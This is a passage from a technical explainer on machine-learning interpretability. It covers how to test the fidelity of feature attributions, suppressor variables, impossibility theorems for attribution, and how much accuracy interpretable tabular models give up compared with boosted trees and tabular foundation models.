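The contributions in step 2 are the Shapley values with independent replacement. A method that conditions on the known features will fail this check when features are correlated, even if it works as intended. For the tall, heavy child in the age example, such a method returns 0.74 and 0.44 instead of 2.12 and −0.94. Passing the check doesn't guarantee good scores on the full model, because the additive model has no interactions. But a method that makes real errors on a simple model is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

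### A test on heart attack screening

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They compared ten kinds of model that used 442,067 people's answers to an American telephone survey to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who has not.

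With all 39 features, every model scored about 0.89. Two of those features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest scan, mostly recorded what happens after heart disease appears. Without them, all ten models' scores fell to about 0.84. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model with terms for some pairs of features, scored 0.843, the same as XGBoost, so it was a realistic model for the task as well as a readable one.

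The researchers ranked the features by their exact overall importance in the boosting machine, and compared this ranking with the ones that attribution methods produced. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $C$ is the number of pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If the true order is A, B, C, D and a method swaps B and C, it gets one of the six pairs wrong, and tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

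| Method, applied to the boosting machine | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.72 | 14% |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | 0.87 | 7% |
| LIME, any number of samples tried | about 0.63 | 19% |

LIME also did poorly at identifying the strongest features. The number of features shared by its top ten and the true top ten, divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, was 0.45. That corresponds to about six correct features and four wrong ones, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe it as getting about half of the ten wrong.

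A "sample" in this study is probably one respondent whose prediction the method explained, because TreeSHAP has a sample count too, even though it needs no random masks. If so, part of Kernel SHAP's improvement is unrelated to fidelity, because even perfect explanations of 25 people would give a noisy estimate of which features matter most across the whole population. This noise can't explain LIME's poor results, which did not improve with more samples. However, the researchers coded categories as whole numbers for LIME, which may have made its results worse if the program treated the code for a state, for example, as a quantity.

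The comparison can also miss errors in sign, because overall importance is usually the average absolute contribution. A method that reversed the sign of every score would still get a perfect tau. The paper also does not explain how it credited pair terms to single features, and a different rule could change the ranking. A developer who plans to show people individual explanations should compare individual scores, as in step 4.

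The study's highest figure, a tau of 0.88 for TreeSHAP, compares TreeSHAP's explanation of XGBoost with the importances in a different model, the boosting machine, so it doesn't measure fidelity. As in the age example, models that predict almost equally well can use correlated features differently, so a perfect explanation of one could score badly against the other. When tau is below 1, we can't tell whether the cause is an error in the explanation or a difference between the models.

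A perfectly faithful attribution would still not have shown whether the screening model treated men and women alike. At the chosen threshold, the model detected a larger share of heart attacks in men than in women, by 12.8 percentage points on average. The researchers then set every term involving sex to zero. Independent replacement would correctly give sex a score of zero in the edited model, but a gap of 4.3 points remained because other features differ between men and women. Adding a separate adjustment for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and also worked for XGBoost.

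### Deleting features

Deletion tests work on the full model itself. The tester replaces some of a case's features with reference values and checks whether the output changes by as much as their scores imply. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as

$$\underset{S}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \bar{x}})\Big),$$

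where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $x_{S \to \bar{x}}$ is the case with the features in $S$ set to their reference values. The correlation runs over many sets $S$ of the same size. Since 30 features have 142,506 sets of five, the tester usually has to rely on a random sample of sets.

Correlation ignores the size of the scores. For the tall, heavy child, setting height to its average lowers the estimate by 2.12, and setting weight to its average raises it by 0.94. The scores 2.12 and −0.94 match these changes exactly. But the scores 0.74 and 0.44 also get a perfect correlation of 1, because with only two deletions, any two scores in the right order do. More features make a high correlation harder to get by luck, but doubling every score still leaves the correlation unchanged. The average squared gap between scores and changes is more informative here. It is 0 for the first pair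 of scores and 1.90 for the second.

Choosing reference values is a problem here too, as in the previous section. Bhatt and colleagues mention several options, including the training average, an input with an output near zero, and values filled in by a generative model. A tester who uses the same reference values as one of the attribution methods gives that method an advantage. As with independent replacement, some of the inputs will be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change only because the input is unusual.

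Deletion can also miss features when any one of them is enough to produce the decision. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has large debts or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both reverses the decision. A method that gives either feature any credit would therefore score worse on a test that deletes one feature at a time. No set of scores, one per feature, can add up to match all three results, so a poor test result may reflect the limits of additive scores in general.

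Bhatt and colleagues also measure whether similar cases with the same output get similar explanations. This is useful, but a method that gave every case the same scores would pass. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that researchers often use one name for different measurements and different names for the same one. One paper may call a property robustness and another stability or even fidelity, so a fidelity score means little without its formula.

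### Retraining without a feature

One way to avoid strange inputs is to delete a feature from the whole data set and train a new model without it. Inputs that lack the feature are then normal for the new model, because it was trained on them. If accuracy falls sharply, the feature was important, and a good attribution method should have ranked it highly.

However, retraining tests the data more than the original model. In the earlier example with height and arm span, deleting height and retraining gives a model that uses arm span and is almost as accurate. A tester would conclude that height hardly matters, although it was the only feature the original model used.

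Weight in the full age model is a less extreme example. Deleting it raises the MSE from 0.25 to 1.13 if the model is not refitted, but only to 0.42 if it is. The larger increase measures how much this model depends on weight, and the smaller one measures how much information weight adds to height. Retraining is the right test for deciding whether to keep collecting a measurement, but a poor test of whether an explanation is true to the model.

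### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods often give different answers for the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) named this the disagreement problem and reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed ran into it in their daily work.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. The two pairs of scores for the tall, heavy child differ in the sign of weight's score, but each pair is correct for the question it was computed to answer. A practitioner should first compare the methods' reference values and replacement rules. If these match, drawing more samples will show whether the difference is noise.

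Agreement between attribution methods is not strong evidence that they are true to the model, because the methods often share assumptions. For example, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give black pixels no attribution when the reference image is black, even if the model relies on those pixels.

Averaging the answers from several methods can give a worse explanation than the best single method. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that combining methods beats using one alone, but they prove only that the average explanation is no further from the best possible explanation than the individual explanations are on average. Their proof also assumes that the same answer is correct for all the methods. The two pairs for the tall, heavy child answer different questions, and averaging them gives 1.43 for height and −0.25 for weight, which is not a correct answer to either question.

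*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much attribution methods disagree by adjusting how the model is trained. This changes the model to suit its explanations, so the developer should check how much accuracy the model loses. A fidelity test is still needed, because two methods can agree on a wrong attribution.

### What a single score cannot show

People often use a feature's score to predict what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many popular methods cannot support this inference. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

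To see the difficulty, suppose four lending models each add a function of savings to functions of other features, and a higher total makes approval more likely. An applicant has savings of 20,000, and the reference value for savings is 0.

| Shape of the savings function | Score for savings | Effect of saving another 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 0.01 per 1,000 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Rises by 0.30 up to 15,000, then falls by 0.02 per 1,000 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
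| Rises by 0.20 up to 10,000, then stays flat | +0.20 | 0 |
| Rises by 0.10 up to 10,000, then falls by 0.01 per 1,000 | 0 | −0.01 |

Someone who sees only a score of +0.20 cannot tell whether the applicant should save more, save less or do nothing. As in the last model, a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference data. A *linear* method scores each feature in an additive model as if it were the only feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent replacement have both properties. SHAP with conditioning is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because weight's score in the age model then depends on height's coefficient. But the theorem still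 applies to it when features are independent, because the two versions of SHAP are then the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues make two further assumptions:

- The feature can take values on both sides of the case's own value, and some of the reference data lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

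Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as a rising output and a falling one, using only the score. The theorem states that for any rule the user might follow,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same measure for models with the second. A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

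The proof extends the savings example. Changing the function far from the case can change the score without changing the model's behaviour near the case, so for any nearby behaviour and any score, there is a model with both. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score. A rule that correctly calls the first model rising 80% of the time will call the second rising just as often, and so will be right about the second only 20% of the time.

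This result is about the worst case. It doesn't show that Shapley values fail to measure what they are defined to measure, or that scores are useless for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they calculate that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time. The calculation works if the reference data average zero, but the paper's stated conditions don't require that. They also allow $n = 2$ with a single reference value of 0.8, where the sign would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

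They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. To find each network's true behaviour, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing when used to tell whether the output changed or which direction raised it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

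The result for direction depends partly on how the researchers read the scores. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature's score was above some threshold. This rule fails even for the age model, where a child one standard deviation lighter than average gets a score of +0.94 for weight, although extra weight lowers the estimate. Dividing the score by the feature's difference from the average recovers the coefficient of −0.94, so a more careful reading of the scores might have worked better for a nearly linear network. The theorem, however, covers every way of reading the scores.

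Several reliable options remain. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover it. For a small enough change, the gradient, if it exists, distinguishes models that react from models that barely do. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. A lender can answer the applicant's question directly by running the model with savings of 21,000. The reader of an additive model doesn't need to do this, because they can already see the savings function, including the part where it falls.

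### Suppressor variables

Suppressor variables improve predictions by cancelling an unwanted part of another feature, as weight does for height in the age model. Weight is a mild example because on its own it is positively correlated with age and explains 46% of the variance in age.

The figures that Bersimas and colleagues published imply a correlation of about 0.89 between height and weight among children of the *same* age. Some children are simply big for their age, and weight helps to identify them. Subtracting weight removes part of the height that has nothing to do with age. The same model is easier to read in this form:

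$$\text{age} = 1.27 \cdot \text{height} - 0.94 \cdot (\text{weight} - 0.9 \cdot \text{height}).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a child's weight and the average weight for that height, so the model lowers the estimate only for children who are heavier than average for their height.

In the strict case, the suppressor has no association with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two measurements, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal to predict and $d$ is unrelated noise. For instance, $x_1$ could be from a sensor over the part of the brain where a seizure occurs, and $x_2$ from a sensor over a healthy part that picks up only the noise. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. The table assumes that signal and noise both have a variance of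 1.

| | Noise sensor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −1 | −0.94 |
| Covariance with the target | 0 | 0.97 |
| MSE with the feature | 0 | 0.25 |
| MSE after dropping it and refitting | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is −1, so the sensors read 0 and −1. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole prediction of 1 to the noise sensor. Conditioning attributes half to each sensor if signal and noise are normally distributed. Either way, a doctor might conclude that the healthy part of the brain shows signs of a seizure.

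### Removing suppressors from an explanation

An older remedy for linear models is to replace each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. The noise sensor then gets 0. In the age model, height gets 1.27 and weight gets 0.97. The positive value for weight is consistent with heavier children usually being older.

Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models with a method they call PatternLocal:

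1. Fit a linear surrogate near the case, for example with LIME or Kernel SHAP.
2. Take real training cases and give more weight to those near the case.
3. Compute the surrogate's output $\tilde{y}$ for each of them.
4. Score each feature by

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda},$$

using the weights from step 2. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when there are few nearby cases.

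In a nonlinear problem with a strict suppressor, gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP all gave the suppressor substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The researchers also present a proof that the suppressor's score is exactly zero, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole data set, which change when nearby cases get more weight. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, so the method only rescales the surrogate's coefficients. For the age model with normally distributed features and Gaussian weighting, the score for the weight feature is positive in a wide neighbourhood but turns negative again when the standard deviation of the weighting falls below about 0.43. The correction therefore works only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain the correlation it is meant to remove.

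Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which they knew which pixels contained the shape that determined the label. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear problems. But when the shapes moved and rotated against smooth background noise, two simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better. Edge detectors don't use the model, so this benchmark measures whether a method finds the informative part of the image, not whether it describes the model.

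A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The distance in the table is how far the scores would have to move to cover the lesions. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Score outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Score outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
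| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

Over all regions, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than integrated gradients. When the researchers counted only regions with scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest distance. Integrated gradients still put a smaller share of its scores outside the lesions, although its results varied widely between scans. These results do not support the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The researchers also tuned the methods on a separate set of images using known answers, which a hospital would not have for real scans.

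### Is it wrong to credit a suppressor?

Gjølbye and colleagues count a high score for a suppressor as a false positive because many people use scores to judge which features carry information about the target. A score for the noise sensor doesn't help a neurologist find where a seizure started, and could lead them to examine the wrong part of the brain.

But the model does use the noise sensor. If the sensor's reading rises by 1, the prediction falls by 1, and if the sensor breaks, the predictions get much worse. An engineer who saw a score of zero might remove the sensor or fail to maintain it. By the definition of fidelity used so far, a score of zero for this suppressor is wrong. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that PatternLocal remains faithful because it starts from a surrogate of the model. But its last step replaces each feature's effect on the surrogate's output with a measure of how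 the feature varies with that output.

The neurologist and the engineer need different numbers. Subhash and colleagues make a similar point about false positives in general. A loan applicant needs a list on which every item would change the decision, while a scientist looking for leads may accept some false leads to avoid missing a discovery.

The same question arises for sparse linear models, even though their fidelity is perfect. A reader can read the coefficient of −0.94 on weight correctly and still conclude that older children weigh less. A strict limit on the number of features can remove a suppressor, but the model then loses the accuracy the suppressor provides. Requiring weight's coefficient to be zero or positive also loses that accuracy in the age model, because the best such model uses height alone. Rewriting the model in terms of weight for a given height preserves accuracy,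 but the reader then has to understand a new feature.

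## Measuring the accuracy a simple model gives up on tabular data

Post hoc attribution leaves the full model's predictions unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Choosing a simple model instead therefore gives up the entire difference in accuracy between the two models. On the age data, dropping weight raises the mean squared error (MSE) from 0.25 to 0.42. On real data both errors are estimates, and a careless comparison can suggest a gap that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

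### How to compare fairly

1. Remove every feature that nobody would know at the time of the prediction. Such a feature leaks the answer, and it can make all models look alike because a single split on it already predicts well. (In the heart attack screening study, two leaked features raised every model's score by about 0.05.)
2. Divide the cases into training, validation and test parts several times, and give every model the same divisions.
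3. Train several kinds of full model. Give each of them, and each simple model, the same budget for tuning.
4. Fit the simple model at every size a reader might accept, and plot its test error against its size. Use validation data to choose the size to deploy, because picking the best point on the test curve flatters the simple model.
5. On each division, subtract one model's error from the other's. Report the average difference with an interval.

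The best full model is hard to guess. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores of 0.819 and 0.792 for XGBoost on two collections of intensive care records, compared with 0.792 and 0.759 for the neural network TabPFN-3. On diabetes and heart disease data, TabPFN-3 leads by about 0.015, which is within the variation between runs. A developer who tried only TabPFN-3 on the intensive care records would have put the accuracy lost with a simple model about 0.03 too low.

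The curve matters because the accuracy lost by using rules depends on how many rules are allowed. For the rule sets extracted from tree ensembles, described in an earlier section, increasing the number of rules from 10 to 25 roughly halved the typical loss.

Subtracting the errors case by case gives a much sharper answer than comparing two separate averages. Suppose the full model gets 86% of 1,000 test cases right and the simple model gets 85%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which seems to make the difference meaningless. But both models faced the same cases. If only the full model is right on $b$ of the $n$ cases and only the simple model is right on $c$, the gap and its standard error are

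$$\frac{b-c}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With $b = 30$ and $c = 20$, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. With $b = 10$ and $c = 0$, it runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the full model is almost certainly better.

The same idea works across data sets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares an earlier TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification data sets and resamples the per-data-set differences in score. TabPFN's average score is 0.026 higher, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.047. That interval is for the average difference across data sets, so a developer with one data set still has to measure the gap on it.

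### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets

The largest recent comparison of simple models is *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the January 2026 benchmark mentioned earlier. It uses 137 regression and 79 binary classification data sets from a public collection, excluding artificial ones. It tests nine methods on regression and seven on classification. Four are tested on both, so there are twelve distinct methods.

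The researchers gave each method up to 50 tuning attempts per data set, within a time limit, and up to 300 seconds on one processor core for final training. They also kept the models small, with at most six levels for an ordinary tree and two pair terms for an explainable boosting machine (EBM). They measured performance by $R^2$ for regression and by the F1 score for classification, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

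| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | EBM | EBM, by a small margin |
| **Next** | Symbolic regression, IGANN, polynomial regression with a lasso | No clear order: logistic regression, trees, GOSDT, IGANN, nearest neighbours |
| **Last** | Linear models, single trees, nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula, and IGANN is an additive model made of small neural networks. When the researchers compared raw scores instead of ranks, they found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression.

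They then tested the models on data unlike the training data. For regression, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, the lasso held up well, and single trees and polynomial regression dropped in rank. The drop for trees makes sense, because a leaf predicts an average of training outcomes and so can't predict a value above the highest one in the training data. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the methods' results were still hard to tell apart.

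Some of the simple models also took a lot of computing time. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary greedy method, with similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long. IGANN was the slowest method on both tasks except for symbolic regression, which the researchers set to use all the time available. Tripling the time for symbolic regression on ten large data sets barely changed its accuracy.

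The researchers also tried to predict from a data set's properties which method would perform best. This worked fairly well for regression, where linear models did badly on curved relationships and trees did badly on nearly straight ones. It mostly failed for classification, so a developer with a yes-or-no target has to fit several kinds of model and compare them.

The benchmark's sixteen entries include no unrestricted model, such as boosted trees or a large neural network. It therefore ranks simple models against each other and cannot show how much less accurate they are than an unrestricted one. Its conclusion that modern interpretable methods can be competitive in accuracy needs evidence from elsewhere.

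### EBMs beside boosted trees and pretrained networks

Until recently, the full model for a table was usually a set of boosted trees, built with a library such as XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. Since 2022, *tabular foundation models* have been a serious rival. These are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. The user gives the model the whole labelled training table and the new cases, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training. The best-known families are TabPFN and TabICL.

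*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tests all these kinds of model on four collections of classification data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 69 | 38 | 181 | 98 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
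| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

When each collection is weighted by its number of data sets, the EBM is about 1.1 points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. Logistic regression is 8.5 points behind TabICLv2. If boosted trees are taken as the full model, an additive model seems to lose almost no accuracy, and on two of the four collections the loss is not measurable. The loss is about three times as large when the full model is one of the newer networks.

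On 119 regression data sets, Eisenberg and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the target. The averages were 0.48 for TabICLv2, 0.54 for CatBoost, 0.59 for XGBoost, 0.60 for the EBM and 0.70 for a linear model with a ridge penalty. The choice of summary can reverse a ranking this close. XGBoost had a worse average $R^2$ than the EBM, 0.50 compared with 0.56, because its errors varied more and squaring gives more weight to the data sets where a model fails badly.

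These figures come from a paper that proposes a new method, and the other models ran with fixed settings. The classification training sets had at most 1,600 rows. A flexible model's advantage can be missed in a small sample, so the gap might be larger with more data.

*TabArena* (2025) is a more neutral source. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), its maintainers chose 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates to represent real tables. It rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess, where a method with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

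$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

In one of *TabArena*'s 2025 tables, the tuned EBM has an Elo rating of 1236 and the tuned CatBoost 1475, so CatBoost should win about 80% of their head-to-head comparisons. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. *TabArena* also reports that, averaged over data sets, the best method's error is 15.0% lower than the EBM's and 7.8% lower than CatBoost's, which implies that CatBoost's error is roughly 8% lower than the EBM's. For many uses, reducing the error from 0.100 to 0.092 would not justify losing a readable model.

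Full models keep improving, however. In the September 2026 leaderboard in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the best method's error is 16.1% lower than that of CatBoost with tuning and ensembling. In the 2025 table, the best method's error was 7.6% lower than that of the same CatBoost configuration. The gap probably grew because other methods improved, although the two tables may not cover the same data sets, and the later one comes from the developer of a competing product. An estimate of the accuracy a simple model gives up can therefore go out of date even if the simple model and the data stay the same.

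### Interpretable tabular foundation models

Several groups tried in 2026 to keep the accuracy of these networks while making their predictions readable. Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, works in five steps:

1. Run TabICLv2 on each training case with that case's label hidden. Record the predicted probabilities and the network's internal description of the case.
2. Fit one sparse linear model to those probabilities for the whole data set.
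3. For a new case, find the 400 training cases with the most similar internal descriptions.
4. Fit a second linear model to what the first one leaves unexplained in that group.
5. Add the two models. The sum produces the prediction, and each coefficient times its feature value gives that feature's contribution.

TICL³ is on average 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, a much smaller loss than the EBM's 3.5 points, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. But its formula is different for every case, and an unreadable network determines both the group of similar cases and the targets for the fit. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a coefficient of zero does not mean the prediction is independent of that feature. A lender therefore could not use a zero coefficient to show that an applicant's age has no effect on the prediction.

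On four artificial tasks, the explanations built into models also identified the relevant features less accurately than post hoc attribution did. The researchers knew which features determined the label in each task, and they scored the overlap between those features and the ones each method ranked highest. TICL³ averaged 0.54 and the EBM 0.46, while LIME applied to the unrestricted TabICLv2 averaged about 0.71. This score measures whether a method finds the features behind the data, which is different from fidelity to the model. The result is still evidence against the assumption that a readable model always leads to better conclusions about the data.

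Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, explain predictions by training cases instead of features. Their KernelICL replaces the last layer of TabICL with a weighted average of training labels, $\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i y_i$, where cases that the network regards as similar get more weight. A doctor could look up the past patients behind a prediction. To measure how many there are, Miftachov and colleagues use the *perplexity* of the weights,

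$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Big),$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ cases share the weight equally.

On 55 data sets, the nearest-neighbour version of KernelICL was 82.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% for a single TabICL network. Miftachov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. But at that accuracy the perplexity, or effective number of training cases behind a prediction, averaged 12% of the training set. That is about 120 cases out of 1,000, far too many to look up. With only five neighbours, few enough for someone to read, accuracy fell to 81.3%, which is 1.8 points below TabICL. When Eisenberg and colleagues ran KernelICL on their own collections, its better version scored 0.5 to 4.6 points below the newer TabICLv2.

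*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents ShapPFN, a network that outputs one contribution per feature and adds them up to make a prediction. The paper describes ShapPFN as competitive with a random forest, which averaged 0.851, while TabPFN v2 reached 0.872 on the same scale. ShapPFN is a much smaller project than TabPFN v2, so the gap can't be attributed to the explanations alone. Comparing ShapPFN with the same small network trained without the explanations would be fairer. ShapPFN also computes each contribution internally, without an explicit rule, so a reader can see how much each feature added to the prediction but not why.

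### When a restriction lowers the error

Restricting the choice of model does not have to reduce accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a limit on the set of models a developer may choose from, without defining which models are interpretable. It analyzes how accuracy changes when the developer picks the model with the lowest training error from the smaller set.

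Let $H$ be all the available models and $I$ the interpretable ones among them. Let $R$ be a model's error on new cases, $R^*_H$ and $R^*_I$ the lowest error possible in each set, and $\hat{h}_H$ and $\hat{h}_I$ the models that the developer actually gets from the training data. Then

$$R(\hat{h}_I) - R(\hat{h}_H) = \underbrace{(R^*_I - R^*_H)}_{\text{limit of the simple class}} - \underbrace{\big[(R(\hat{h}_H) - R^*_H) - (R(\hat{h}_I) - R^*_I)\big]}_{\text{overfitting avoided}}.$$

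The first term is never negative, since the smaller set cannot contain a better model than the larger one. The bracket compares how far each chosen model falls short of the best in its set, and it is usually positive because a smaller set gives less room to fit noise. The restriction lowers the error when it prevents more error from overfitting than it adds by reducing flexibility. If the interpretable set contains the best model in the larger set, the first term is zero and only the possible benefit from less overfitting remains.

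The age data show both outcomes. If the variables are normally distributed, the expected mean squared error (MSE) on new children depends on how many children are in the training data.

| Children in the training data | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Height and weight | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

With four children, leaving out weight improves the predictions, and with five or more it makes them worse. If the recorded ages had extra random error with a variance of 1, height alone would predict slightly better with up to ten children.

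Developers should therefore compare models at the amount of data they will have in practice, and repeat the comparison as the data grow. In the January 2026 benchmark, symbolic regression ranked well on small data sets but lower on large ones, where its formulas stayed short even though the data could have supported longer ones.

### The Rashomon argument

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) makes a much stronger claim, that for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones. Rudin presents this as a reply to Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complexity, and thinks Breiman concluded this because the simple models he knew were linear models and greedy trees. In a linear model, the predicted risk of re-arrest has to change by the same amount with every year of age, while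 in an additive model it can fall and then level off.

Rudin's theoretical case draws on work with Lesia Semenova and others about Rashomon sets, the collections of near-best models described earlier. It goes as follows:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from sample to sample, so models chosen on training data do worse on new data.
2. The developer notices and moves to a simpler class of models.
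3. In that class, a larger share of the models come close to the best, so noise leads to a large Rashomon set.
4. A large Rashomon set contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Simple functions can approximate complex ones, so a neighbourhood of sufficient size is likely to contain a simple model.

More precisely, suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it. If $N$ balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least $N$ simple models, one in each ball.

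We can test the claim about noise on the age data. We follow *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) and define the Rashomon set as every linear model whose MSE is within 15% of the lowest.

| | Ages as recorded | With extra random error of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest MSE | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Highest MSE allowed | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| MSE of the height-only model | 0.42 (outside the set) | 1.42 (inside the set) |
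| Weight's coefficient across the set | −1.38 to −0.50 | −1.93 to 0.05 |

Noise brings the simple model within the margin, as Rudin argues. But this happens only if the margin is a percentage. The height-only model's error is 0.17 higher in both columns, so a fixed margin of 0.1 would exclude it in both. Noise raises the unavoidable error, which makes the same 0.17 a smaller percentage of the total.

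For yes-or-no outcomes, label noise shrinks the accuracy gap between two models. If a share $\rho$ of the labels flip at random, an error rate of $e$ becomes $\rho + (1 - 2\rho)e$. When a fifth of the labels flip, error rates of 4% and 8% become 22.4% and 24.8%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4.

The inference that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model is weaker. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* reports results for two standard data sets. On both, many trained models came within 15% of the lowest MSE, but none of these models was simple. On California house prices there were 16, all boosted trees. On wine quality there were 27, made up of 16 forests or similar tree ensembles and 11 boosted trees.

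This shows that counting near-best models is not enough to establish that one of them is simple. It doesn't refute the theory, because the set contained only models that somebody had trained. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that such a pool captures only the part of the full Rashomon set that the chosen training procedures can reach. A good sparse model could exist outside the pool.

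Counting the good models within a single simple class can make simple models look better than they are. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that with only ten features and four levels, the Rashomon set of sparse trees may exceed $10^{12}$ trees. All of them perform nearly as well as the best *sparse* tree, but that tree may be much less accurate than the full model. Many of the trees are also near copies, such as those that make the same splits in a different order.

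Rudin states two conditions for the argument: there is enough noise, and the simple class can approximate the complex one well. A developer can rarely check the second condition except by fitting a good simple model and measuring its error, at which point the theory is no longer needed. The argument is most useful as a reason to try a sparse model when several very different full models perform alike, before deciding that the problem needs a complex one.

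Rudin's practical evidence includes the work on New York's power grid, described earlier, where boosting did not improve on logistic regression at predicting manhole fires. Results from the newer benchmarks are more mixed. On average, EBMs perform close to boosted trees, which supports Rudin's claim, but they are further behind the pretrained networks. An EBM with a curve for every feature is also not very sparse.

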